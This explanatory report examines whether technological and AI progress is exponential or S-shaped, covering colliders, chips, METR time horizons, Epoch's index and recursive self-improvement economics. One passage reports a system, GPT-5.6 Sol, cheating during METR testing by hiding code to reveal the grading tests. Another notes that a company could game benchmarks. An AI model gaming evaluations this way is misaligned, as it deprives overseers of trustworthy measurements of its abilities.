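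CERN's next collider would cost about 15 billion Swiss francs. Swissinfo's *Un anillo para descifrar el cosmos* (2026) reports that CERN's Council backed it in May 2026 and that a final decision is due in 2028. From about 2045, its first version would collide electrons and positrons, at no more than 365 GeV, because physicists want cleaner collisions for studying the Higgs boson. They have ideas for new types of accelerator, such as one that uses waves in a plasma, an electrically charged gas, but *Considerations On Energy Frontier Colliders After LHC* (2017) places colliders of this type more than two decades away.

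Ekers also describes a selection effect. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price had listed three possible outcomes when a field reaches a ceiling: progress becomes chaotic, the field dies out, or a new technology or reorganization starts another period of exponential growth. If fields that stop growing tend to die out, nearly all the active ones will have unbroken exponential records, so these records exaggerate how reliably new technologies arrive. Particle physics survived its slowdown partly by improving a different quantity, the luminosity of its colliders, which determines how many collisions they produce. According to Shiltsev and Zimmermann, luminosity rose more than a millionfold in fifty years.

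### Improvements that multiply

Engineers can often combine improvements instead of replacing an old technology with a new one, and the effects then multiply. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) proves a theorem about such cases and applies it to AI systems, but the mathematics holds for any technology.

In the theorem, performance is the product of several logistic curves with the same initial growth rate, r, and evenly spaced midpoints. When quantities multiply, their continuous growth rates add. If three factors have reached shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ of their ceilings, performance grows at:

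r(1 − p₁) + r(1 − p₂) + r(1 − p₃)

The growth rate starts close to 3r. It falls to about 2r when the first factor saturates, to about r when the second does, and finally to zero. The table shows an example in which r is 12% a year and the midpoints come in years 30, 60 and 90.

| Year | Growth per year | Doubling time | Share of final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36% | 1.9 years | less than a billionth |
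| 45 | 24% | 2.9 years | 0.05% |
| 75 | 12% | 5.7 years | 12% |
| 105 | 2% | 39 years | 85% |

By year 45, the growth rate has fallen by a third, although the last factor is still 45 years from its midpoint. Ge and colleagues call growth exponential until that midpoint, while noting that its rate declines before then. Under the stricter definition, which requires a constant percentage rate, growth stops being exponential much earlier.

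The example also shows that a slowdown can be a misleading guide to how much growth remains. On a single logistic curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen by a third when the level reaches a third of its ceiling, so the level can only triple from there. In year 45 of the example, the level can still rise about 1,800-fold despite the slowdown.

Moore used the same reasoning in 1975, when he expected cleverer design to add little more to the growth in components per chip. Larger chips and finer lines alone would have produced a 640-fold increase over the previous sixteen years, or a doubling about every 21 months, which is close to the two-year doubling he predicted.

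But the early slowdown in the theorem depends on all the factors growing from the start. In the model that Ge and colleagues fit to AI data, one factor stays at 1, and so has no effect, until developers introduce the technique it represents. A series of such factors can produce steady growth. For example, one improvement could raise performance a hundredfold at 35% a year, which takes about 13 years, and another could start as it finishes. Growth would then stay constant until the last improvement was nearly complete. Steady growth would still need new factors, and they would have to arrive as regularly as technologies that replace one another.

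Equal S-curves that arrive at regular intervals produce linear growth if they add and exponential growth if they multiply. Three waves of invention that each add 100 new products make 300 products, while three tenfold improvements make a thousandfold improvement. *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) adds S-curves to model the cumulative number of well-known AI systems. It forecasts that the current wave will fade around 2035 to 2040 unless a fundamental breakthrough comes. Addition makes sense for a count of systems, but the model has no rule for when another wave will start, so the forecast leaves open whether one will come in time to sustain growth.

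### Whether the chain has its own ceiling

Modis argues that a chain of S-curves forms a larger S-curve, which also levels off. His examples include the discovery of the stable chemical elements, which came in four waves over three centuries, and the Italian railway network, which grew in three waves. Both had obvious limits, since nature contains a fixed number of stable elements and Italy has limited room for railways. These examples show that a chain of S-curves can level off, but not that computing is close to doing so.

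Modis expects the S-curves in a chain to be longest and largest in the middle of the overall growth, as in his analysis of Windows versions. He expects the slow periods between them to last about as long as the fast ones. In 2012, he forecast a lull of about twenty years for microchips and PC operating systems, with new S-curves possible from about 2030.

This was a good forecast for the cost of a transistor but not for computing as a whole, because operations per dollar on AI chips kept growing quickly.

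Modis would take shorter technology lifetimes as a sign that growth was nearing its end, while Kurzweil would take them as a sign that progress was speeding up. Deciding between these views also requires counting the doublings each technology delivers. Growth is accelerating if lifetimes halve and each technology still delivers as many doublings as the last, but it is slowing if the number of doublings falls faster than the lifetimes do.

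Kurzweil responds to the idea of a ceiling by arguing that demand drives the development of the next technology. When researchers could no longer shrink vacuum tubes, for example, they had more reason to develop something else. He adds that each stage provides better tools for the next and changing markets keep creating opportunities, so innovation does not exhaust its resources the way rabbits exhaust their food.

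Demand can fund more research, but it can't guarantee that a better technology exists or is affordable. Physicists wanted higher energies and had ideas for reaching them, but growth still slowed. Computing has a better chance of sustaining its growth because its customers spend far more. But after 2004 they didn't get the faster clocks they wanted, and designers gave them more cores instead.

A fair test of Kurzweil's view needs a deadline, because otherwise he could always say that the next technology was on its way. It would count against his view if spending on research into new kinds of computer rose for a decade while price-performance, at a fixed precision and in constant dollars, grew much more slowly than before. Modis could similarly protect his view by calling any boom the start of a new S-curve. It would count against his view if a new technology took over without a lull and delivered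 at least as many doublings as integrated circuits have.

### What counts as one technology

These tests only work if people agree on what counts as a technology. Kurzweil treats integrated circuits as a new technology, although they use transistors as switches, as the previous generation did. If the switching device defines a technology, his list has only four entries, and the transistor has led for more than sixty years. If manufacturing methods or circuit designs define it, integrated circuits alone contain many technologies.

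Jurvetson's warning about segments chosen by eye applies here. Someone who puts a boundary wherever growth picked up will find something like an S-curve between each pair of boundaries. A logistic curve has three adjustable parameters, so a chain of five has fifteen, which is enough to fit almost any uneven rise.

The boundaries therefore have to be based on something other than performance, such as the physical principle a device uses. This is easier for accelerators, because physicists can classify them by how they accelerate particles and whether the beams collide. For computing, one could classify technologies by their switching device, date each by its first commercial use, and only then check whether growth had slowed before each change.

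### Candidates to succeed transistor shrinking

In 2001, Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He thought three-dimensional circuits would come next, and also mentioned carbon nanotubes and optical, DNA and quantum computing. By 2026, none of them had replaced the silicon chip.

Three-dimensional circuits have been the most successful, mainly in memory. Manufacturers sell flash memory with more than 300 layers of storage cells, and AI chips use stacks of DRAM. Some processors also have an extra memory chip stacked above or below them. But the transistors that do the calculations still lie in a single layer, partly because stacking them would make it harder to remove the heat.

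Light already carries data between computers, and increasingly between chips, but optical processors remain specialized or experimental. DNA can store data and solve small problems in the laboratory, but it is far too slow to compete with a chip. Quantum computers may eventually be much faster at certain tasks, such as simulating molecules, but they offer no general advantage for ordinary programs.

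The recent growth in AI computing has come largely from graphics processors, matrix units and number formats that use fewer bits. These all rely on integrated circuits, which are already the fifth technology on Kurzweil's list. If a new design were enough to count as a sixth, many earlier designs should count too, and the list would be much longer than five.

Carbon nanotubes come closest to a direct replacement for silicon transistors, and they show how far behind a new technology can start. In 2019, researchers at MIT built a working processor from about 14,000 nanotube transistors. Each half of NVIDIA's B200 has about 7 million times as many, a difference of 23 doublings. If nanotube processors doubled their transistor count every year and silicon chips every three years, nanotubes would need about 34 years to catch up. They could catch up sooner if manufacturers could reuse existing chip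 designs and factory equipment.

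## Whether measured AI progress is exponential or S-shaped

Developers have used the growth in computing power to train more capable AI systems, but that does not mean ability has also grown exponentially. Ability has no natural unit, so the same progress can look like a straight line, an S-curve or explosive growth depending on the scale used to measure it.

### Why test scores level off

Most AI tests report the percentage of problems a system solves, so the best score has to level off at or below 100% even if the systems keep improving.

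Steady exponential improvement can even produce an exact logistic curve. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, models a system's chance of completing a task as:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the length of task at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. If h grows exponentially, (t/h)^β shrinks exponentially, and p follows a logistic curve with its inflection point at h = t.

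Suppose β is 1 and h doubles every four months. The score on one-hour tasks then rises from 10% to 90% in about two years, while h goes from 7 minutes to 9 hours. After that the score hardly changes, although h keeps doubling. An S-shaped curve in the scores therefore does not show that ability is levelling off.

### Measuring ability in hours

METR reports h itself, which it calls the 50% time horizon. Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* to express AI ability in terms of human work. They timed skilled people on tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and had AI systems attempt the same tasks. They then found the task length at which each system's predicted success rate was 50%. A horizon has no maximum value, so in principle it can grow exponentially as long as AI keeps improving.

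The horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, though people often mistake it for the time a system can work alone. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. A 50% success rate also hides a lot of variation between tasks. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

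In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded its set from 170 to 228 tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 systems. The table gives five of these estimates and METR's results for two later systems. OpenAI developed GPT-4, o3 and GPT-5, and Anthropic developed the Claude systems.

| AI system | Date | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
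| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |

In March 2026, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. The figure for Opus 4.6 includes the correction, but the figures in the rows above it do not.

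The estimated growth rate depends on where the trend starts and on which tasks METR uses.

| Trend starts in | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set | Growth per year, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

The enlarged task set makes growth since 2023 look faster because it lowered GPT-4's estimate by 35% and raised GPT-5's by 55%. METR did not test the oldest systems on the new tasks, so the trend from 2019 combines old and new estimates. Poleg, who charts METR's results up to April 2026, reports similar doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023.

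A single exponential would have the same doubling time from any starting date, apart from noise. These doubling times fall by more than half as the starting date moves from 2019 to 2024, so progress probably accelerated. As with the century-long records of computation, either a switch from one constant rate to a faster one or continuous acceleration would produce this pattern.

### How accurate the horizons are

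METR has few tasks of the length that the best systems can now handle, and those tasks are poorly measured. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical blog post, points out that the original set had only 14 tasks that take people between one and four hours, the range the leading systems reached in 2025. The topics of these tasks were public, so a company could raise its models' measured horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to.

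The enlarged set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but people completed only five of them under timed conditions, so METR estimated the length of the other 26. METR found that about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. It has probably overestimated the length of the tasks with the longest estimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest systems. METR's rough correction lowered those horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out a correction of between zero and 60%.

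A few tasks can also change the result substantially. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks, but only 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones METR keeps private. Most of the difference comes from five public machine-learning research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

Better results can also, oddly, shorten the fitted horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes to successes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The unexpected failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve flatter, so it crossed 50% at a longer task length.

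Some systems also cheat. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than with any other public system it had run on the same software. In one case, the system hid code in its intermediate answers to reveal the tests that would grade its final answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR treated these attempts.

Kwa (METR, 2026) says many people overstate the precision of the measurements. But errors of this size have only a modest effect on the long-run growth rate. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the time horizon rose about 205-fold in 35 months, doubling every 4.5 months. With the private-task figure for Opus 4.6, the doubling time is 5 months. No plausible correction to one system's measurement would erase seven doublings. The errors do make it hard to tell whether the doubling time is still shrinking, because an error of a factor of two equals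 about four months of progress.

### Tasks that take a working week

METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours with the enlarged set, whose longest tasks take less than 30 hours. The horizon has no upper limit by definition, but any set of tasks limits how long a horizon it can measure. If METR had kept using these tasks, its chart would have flattened for the same reason that test scores do.

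METR has since changed what it tests. In September 2026, it assessed Claude Opus 5.5 with five tasks, including a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model quickly (METR, 2026). In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results for public systems in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

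*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays an account of these results from the news site The Information. It says that recent systems such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The systems still do worse than people on work that requires judgement and has no easily checked answer.

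The new figure is close to the earlier trend. Assuming a 40-hour working week, the horizon rose 3.3-fold in the seven months between Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra, doubling every four months. The comparison is rough because METR added longer tasks in between and the estimate for Opus 4.6 is uncertain. Still, the results show no sign of a slowdown in 2026.

### A logistic fit and its ceiling

Before these results came out, Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that METR's data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading systems, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's inflection point was 6 June 2025, so if they were right, absolute growth had already been slowing for eight months when they published.

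They also fitted a model that multiplies two components, each following its own S-curve, as in their theorem about products of logistic curves. The first is the ability of the base system, which comes from its size and training data. The second is reasoning, the ability to work through a problem in steps before answering, which OpenAI introduced as a trained skill with o1-preview in September 2024. In the fitted model, base ability passed its inflection point on 21 November 2024, and reasoning was due to pass its own on 6 June 2026.

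The table gives the average squared error of each curve, with horizons in minutes.

| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single logistic | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, each logistic | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, each a flexible curve | 512 |
| Base and reasoning, each exponential | 2,875 |

The single logistic seems to fit more than ten times as well as METR's exponential, but Ge and colleagues say the comparison is unfair because the curves were chosen by different criteria. They chose their logistic to minimize the error in the table, while METR chose its exponential to minimize errors in the logarithm of the horizon. The logistic also has an extra parameter, and nobody tested either curve on data it had not been fitted to.

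#### Minutes or logarithms

Measuring errors in minutes gives the latest systems almost all the influence over the fitted curve. On the original tasks, GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a horizon of 173 minutes. A 10% error is about half a minute for GPT-4 and 17 minutes for Codex-Max, so after squaring, the Codex-Max error counts about a thousand times as much. A curve could put GPT-4 at four times its true horizon, and the squared error would still be smaller than from missing Codex-Max by 10%.

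With logarithms, a 10% error counts the same for every system. That suits a test of exponential growth, which is growth at a constant percentage rate, and it lets the data from 2019 to 2023 meaningfully affect the result. It also suits the measurement errors, which are roughly multiplicative in METR's intervals.

The logistic curve's close fit is also misleading, because the curve is partly fitting noise. Its average squared error of 27 corresponds to a typical miss of about five minutes, but METR's confidence interval for Codex-Max runs from 81 to 411 minutes.

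#### Comparing the ceiling with later systems

The ceiling of a logistic curve is twice its level at the inflection point. On the tasks that Ge and colleagues used, the horizon was 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for xAI's Grok 4 in July. The fitted curve must therefore have been at about 100 minutes at its inflection point in early June, which puts its ceiling at about 200 minutes.

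| AI system | Horizon in minutes | Multiple of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, original tasks | 289 | 1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, enlarged set | 719 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, private tasks only | 431 | 2.2 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | at least 960 | at least 4.8 |

METR published the figure for Opus 4.5 in December 2025, before Ge and colleagues released their paper. That system alone does not refute the curve, since its confidence interval on the original tasks runs from 110 to 1,268 minutes. Opus 4.6 is stronger evidence against the curve. The enlarged task set tends to give recent systems longer horizons, and it raised GPT-5's by 55%. Raising the curve's ceiling by the same percentage brings it to only 310 minutes. Opus 4.6's horizon is more than twice that on all tasks and 1.4 times that on the private ones.

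The two-part model took longer to test because its forecast stayed close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, has a reported horizon of a working week. Extending METR's original trend from Codex-Max, with a doubling every 196 days, gives a horizon of about eight hours for that month. The reported horizon is about five times as long, so progress was faster than the exponential forecast and much faster than the plateau.

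Ge and colleagues wanted to show how little the data could rule out, and did not offer either curve as a firm forecast. They considered continued exponential growth plausible, but wrote that progress would plateau unless another breakthrough as important as reasoning arrived. Someone defending this claim could say that such a breakthrough came in 2026, but would need to identify it by evidence other than the growth it is meant to explain.

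A higher ceiling could still exist even though this one failed. METR rejects logistic fits because it sees no sign of slowing and because small differences in early data produce very different ceilings. The second reason is stronger, because a slowdown could be too small to see. When a logistic curve is at 5% of its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by only 5%, which is far too little to notice in these data. The ceiling could therefore be twenty times the current level. At a doubling every four months, the horizon would come close to such a ceiling in about two years.

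#### Counting AI systems instead

Jin and colleagues, who model AI as a sum of S-curves, estimate that the current wave grew fastest in mid-2024. But their data are counts of AI systems and AI papers, neither of which measures ability. If a company replaces ten specialized systems with one general system, the count falls even though the company's technology has improved.

Their fits are also hard to reconcile. They put the fastest growth at 2017 for systems from universities, late 2021 for collaborations and late 2022 for companies. If all three groups were slowing by 2023, their total should have been slowing too, but the separate fit for all systems puts the fastest growth about a year and a half later. Systems from other kinds of organization might account for some of the gap. More likely, the fits couldn't locate the inflection points because the data ended too close to them, in 2023.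 METR's horizons grew at least as fast after 2024 as before, so the forecast has not been a useful guide to ability so far.

### Whether each doubling is an equal gain

A straight line on METR's chart means the horizon grows by a constant percentage. The line represents steady progress in ability only if each doubling of task length makes a task harder by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) tested this assumption in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems.

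They used item-response theory, a set of methods from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty and each student's ability at the same time. Here the students are AI systems and the questions are tasks. A task is difficult if few systems complete it, however long it takes people. They then fitted a flexible curve relating a task's difficulty to the time people take to complete it.

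The difficulty of a task for AI rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a person, except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. A task that takes a person 25 minutes is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes 3. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

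Nguyen and Fithian checked their models by fitting them to some groups of tasks and predicting success on the rest. Their average predictions beat a standard model's on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, roughly the generation of GPT-4. For some of these systems, the new estimates fall outside METR's confidence intervals.

They do not dispute the exponential trend, and one of their results supports it. Their estimates of ability, plotted without converting them into human time, lay almost exactly on METR's published horizons after a change of scale. METR's method assumes difficulty is linear in the logarithm of time, so it averages over the flat stretch. Its horizons for the GPT-4 generation may be poor estimates of task length, but they still track ability well.

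The result matters more for the future, because nobody knows whether difficulty will keep rising steadily as tasks lengthen to weeks or months. If it rises more slowly, the horizon could grow sharply after a small gain in ability. If it rises faster, the horizon could stall while ability keeps improving.

### The case for a superexponential horizon

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that published the scenario AI 2027 in 2025, argues that the horizon should grow faster than exponentially. Its main reason is that longer tasks may need few new skills. To go from one-minute to one-hour tasks, a system has to learn to plan, keep track of its work and recover from mistakes. A system that can already do these things on a one-month task may need to learn little more to handle a two-month task.

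A second reason comes from the definition of the horizon. People can carry out projects of almost any length, at least in teams. If an AI system matched them on every project, its success rate would not fall to 50% at any length, so its horizon would be infinite. If AI reaches that level on some date, the horizon has to grow faster than any exponential before then.

Suppose the next doubling of the horizon takes four months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times are 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on, which sum to 4/(1 − 0.9), or 40 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in a little over three years. This growth is hyperbolic, but the infinity comes from the scale used to measure ability. Ability at that date is finite and equal to that of people, so an infinite horizon does not imply that technology itself explodes.

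The two forecasts are hard to tell apart at first. If the doubling time shrinks, the horizon after one year is only 1.3 times as long as it would be with steady doubling every four months, a difference well within METR's margin of error. After two years, it is 6.5 times as long.

Critics have compared the scenario's predictions with what happened. On the forum LessWrong, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported that GPT-5 had an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, meaning it was predicted to complete tasks of that length four times out of five. Another commenter replied that the superexponential line in AI 2027 reached four hours by the end of 2025. Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an 80% horizon of just over an hour. That counts against this particular curve, but a superexponential trend that began more slowly would still fit the data.

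The full record gives mixed support to the argument that doubling times keep shrinking. METR found that an exponential fitted its data on systems released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a hyperbola did. The doubling time has shortened since then, but the 3.6 months (about 110 days) that Faisal reports is longer than the 89 days METR gave in January for the period since 2024. A step up to a faster exponential rate fits the evidence at least as well as doubling times that keep shrinking.

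#### Real work inside AI companies

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam objects that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. METR gives a system full instructions and grades the result automatically, whereas real projects depend on earlier conversations and on judgements that no program can score. Using OpenAI's data on its own research tasks, he finds that the 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than AI 2027 or an extension of METR's trend would predict.

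OpenAI's data show lower ability on real work than METR's tasks do. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. If success falls with task length as in METR's formula, the 50% horizon on this work rose from roughly 50 minutes to a little over two hours, compared with about a week on METR's tasks.

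The difference in growth is smaller, at least at 50% success. An increase from 50 minutes to just over two hours in about seven months is a doubling every five months, compared with every four on METR's tasks. This does not contradict Naam, who uses a stricter success rate and a shorter period. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have given the agents different tasks as the agents improved. The figures understate progress if the researchers handed over harder work, and overstate it if they learned to choose suitable tasks.

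### Epoch's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the problem of human time by leaving it out of its Capabilities Index. The index combines the results of many tests into a single scale, using item-response methods like those of Nguyen and Fithian. A system gains more points for solving problems that few others can solve, and researchers can add harder tests as systems reach 100% on old ones. The units are arbitrary, so a score of 150 does not mean 50% more ability than a score of 100.

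On such a scale, constant growth in points corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon, so a straight line on Epoch's linear-scale chart means the same as one on METR's logarithmic chart. Both METR's formula and Epoch's method relate success to the gap between ability and difficulty, and Nguyen and Fithian found that ability on METR's tasks rises almost in proportion to the logarithm of the horizon.

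In data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. Since late 2024 it has risen by about 14 points a year. OpenAI's version of the index, which the Russian report describes, gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025. These figures suggest two exponential periods with a break in 2024. METR's doubling time is likewise shorter for recent systems. The break came a few months before o1-preview, so trained reasoning probably did not start the faster growth, though it may explain much of it.

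Some newer evidence points to a second acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a METR investigation of Anthropic's progress. METR concluded that capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate includes systems that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz accepts that, with public systems alone, a case could be made for a single jump at Claude Mythos and an otherwise steady rate.

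Including unreleased systems gives a more current picture of what a company can do, but it can exaggerate acceleration if the earlier record contains only public systems. A company may finish a system months before releasing it, so adding unreleased systems only at the end places the latest points months earlier than their release dates would. A fair comparison would date every system by when the company finished training it.

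### Training, spending and what happens if spending levels off

Much of the improvement in AI has come from using more computation. Epoch AI estimated that the computation used in the largest training runs grew four- to fivefold a year from 2010 to early 2024, while the cost of these runs grew about 2.4-fold a year from 2016. On a logarithmic scale, higher spending accounts for a little more than half of the growth in computation. The rest came from cheaper computation and longer training runs.

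Growth in sales of AI computing power slowed after 2023, however, just as the horizon and Epoch's index were rising faster. Developers may need a year or more to turn new chips into better systems, and they use many of the chips to serve customers. They also found better ways to train systems, most clearly with reasoning. Extending the horizon's trend therefore assumes that developers will keep finding better methods as well as adding chips.

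A simple calculation shows how much the horizon's growth depends on spending. Suppose training computation grows 4.5-fold a year and better methods make each unit of computation three times as useful every year. Effective computation then grows 13.5-fold a year. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows eightfold a year, so it is proportional to effective computation raised to the power of ln 8/ln 13.5, or about 0.8. Now suppose spending stops growing, while computation per dollar keeps rising by 49% a year, its recent rate for AI chips, and methods keep improving as before. Effective computation then grows about 4.5-fold a year (1.49 × 3), and the horizon doubles about every seven months.

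| What keeps improving | Growth in effective computation per year | Doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Spending, chips and methods | 13.5-fold | 4 months |
| Chips and methods | 4.5-fold | 7 months |
| Chips only | 1.5-fold | 26 months |

In this example, when spending stops growing, progress continues along a slower exponential, so the curve on a logarithmic chart bends but does not reach a ceiling. A system's horizon would grow from one week to one year, or about 50 working weeks, in just under two years at the original rate, a little over three years with flat spending, and about twelve years if only chips improved.

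The calculation probably understates the effect of flat spending, because researchers need computing power to test new methods. If they could no longer expand their experiments, methods would improve more slowly too, and the result would move from the second row towards the third. It would move the other way if AI systems took over enough of the research to make up for the missing computing power.

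## Whether AI now speeds up its own development

Kurzweil and Moravec assumed that computers would take over research on computers. AI systems now write code, run experiments and suggest ideas at the companies that build them, so economists can start to test that assumption. The economists' models are mostly about software rather than chips, because a company can adopt a better training method much sooner than it can build a better chip.

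### The returns to AI research

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a loop in which better software makes AI systems more capable, more capable systems do more of the research, and that research improves the software further. They measure software by its efficiency, which doubles when training a system to the same ability takes half as much computation. Training a system to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, took about 700 times less computation in 2026 than in 2019, so efficiency by this measure rose about 2.5-fold a year.

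The returns parameter, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles once. It equals 1/b, where b is Bloom and colleagues' exponent for how quickly research gets harder. This gives an r of about 5 for chips and about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole.

If AI supplies all the research input, and doubling software efficiency doubles that input, the feedback exponent (2 − b in the earlier chip example) is 2 − 1/r, which is above 1 only if r is above 1. In the table, the first doubling takes a year.

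| r | Feedback exponent | Fifth doubling takes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 16 years | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 1 | 1 year | Exponential growth |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 months | Infinite after about 3.4 years |

If growth has been steady, r is the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency and input have each roughly tripled every year, which makes r about 1, the border between slowing down and speeding up.

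Neither rate is well known. Estimates of software efficiency growth in the studies they list range from 1.5-fold to 10-fold a year. Research input combines staff, which grew two- to threefold a year at the leading companies, and computing power, which grew about 3.3-fold. The next table shows how much r depends on these figures. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a system learns to predict text.

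| What the estimate covers | Growth in efficiency per year | r if research input triples each year | r if it doubles each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, small systems | 1.5-fold | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Pretraining, largest systems | 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Pretraining, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| All training methods, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| All training methods, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 | 3.3 |

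These values are consistent with anything from a rapid slowdown to explosive growth. They also come from years when people did nearly all the research, and r could change as AI takes over the easier parts.

### Scarce inputs and slow steps

An r above 1 produces acceleration only if AI labour can replace the other inputs to research. Computing time for experiments may be the hardest to replace. A company with ten times as many AI researchers but no more chips would have ten times as many ideas to test on the same machines. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs and nearly all the rest went to experiments.

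To measure how easily labour can replace experiments, economists have studied how companies responded when the relative prices of the two changed, but the results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. They also suggest a much cheaper survey asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

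Acceleration also requires that no slow step remains. A research project might take 100 days, 90 of them spent on work AI can do and 10 on work it can't. If AI makes its part ten times faster, the project takes 9 + 10 = 19 days, which is only about 5.3 times faster. Doubling the speed of AI's part raises this to only 6.9 times. The project's speedup is limited to ten times, the same as for a program that has to run a tenth of its work in sequence.

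According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the company's AI produces so much code that human review has become the constraint. A company can try to automate review too, but the next slowest step would then limit its progress.

Parts of the software that AI cannot improve can limit overall progress. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that each use half the computation, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated all the computation in that process, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such imbalances to cause growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part accounts for most of the computation. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its maximum speed can never run more than twice as fast on that chip.

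Better methods may also need bigger computers. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that recent improvements in software have helped large systems much more than small ones. In the extreme case, a method has no benefit until a company has enough computing power to use it. If the company stopped adding chips, its AI could keep discovering better methods without producing a more capable system.

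### Whether information is replacing other inputs in the economy

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, asked the same question about substitution for the whole economy. The answer depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily companies switch to an input when it becomes relatively cheaper. If the elasticity between computers and labour is above 1, cheaper computers take a growing share of total costs. If it is below 1, their share shrinks, and growth eventually depends on whatever computers can't replace, such as food, in Nordhaus's example.

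In Nordhaus's model, output depends on labour and on "information capital", such as computers and software, whose productivity grows at a constant rate. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is above 1, capital's share of income approaches 100%, and output becomes proportional to the amount of capital multiplied by its productivity. Because companies invest part of their output in more capital, rising productivity makes capital grow faster each year. The growth rate eventually rises exponentially, so output grows as a double exponential. Nordhaus calls this a singularity, although output stays finite at every date.

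He simulated an economy with constant labour, capital productivity growing by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25. Growth stayed moderate for decades, then exceeded the range of his chart after about 70 years. Wage growth also accelerated, reaching 200% a year in year 80, even though labour's share of income was approaching zero.

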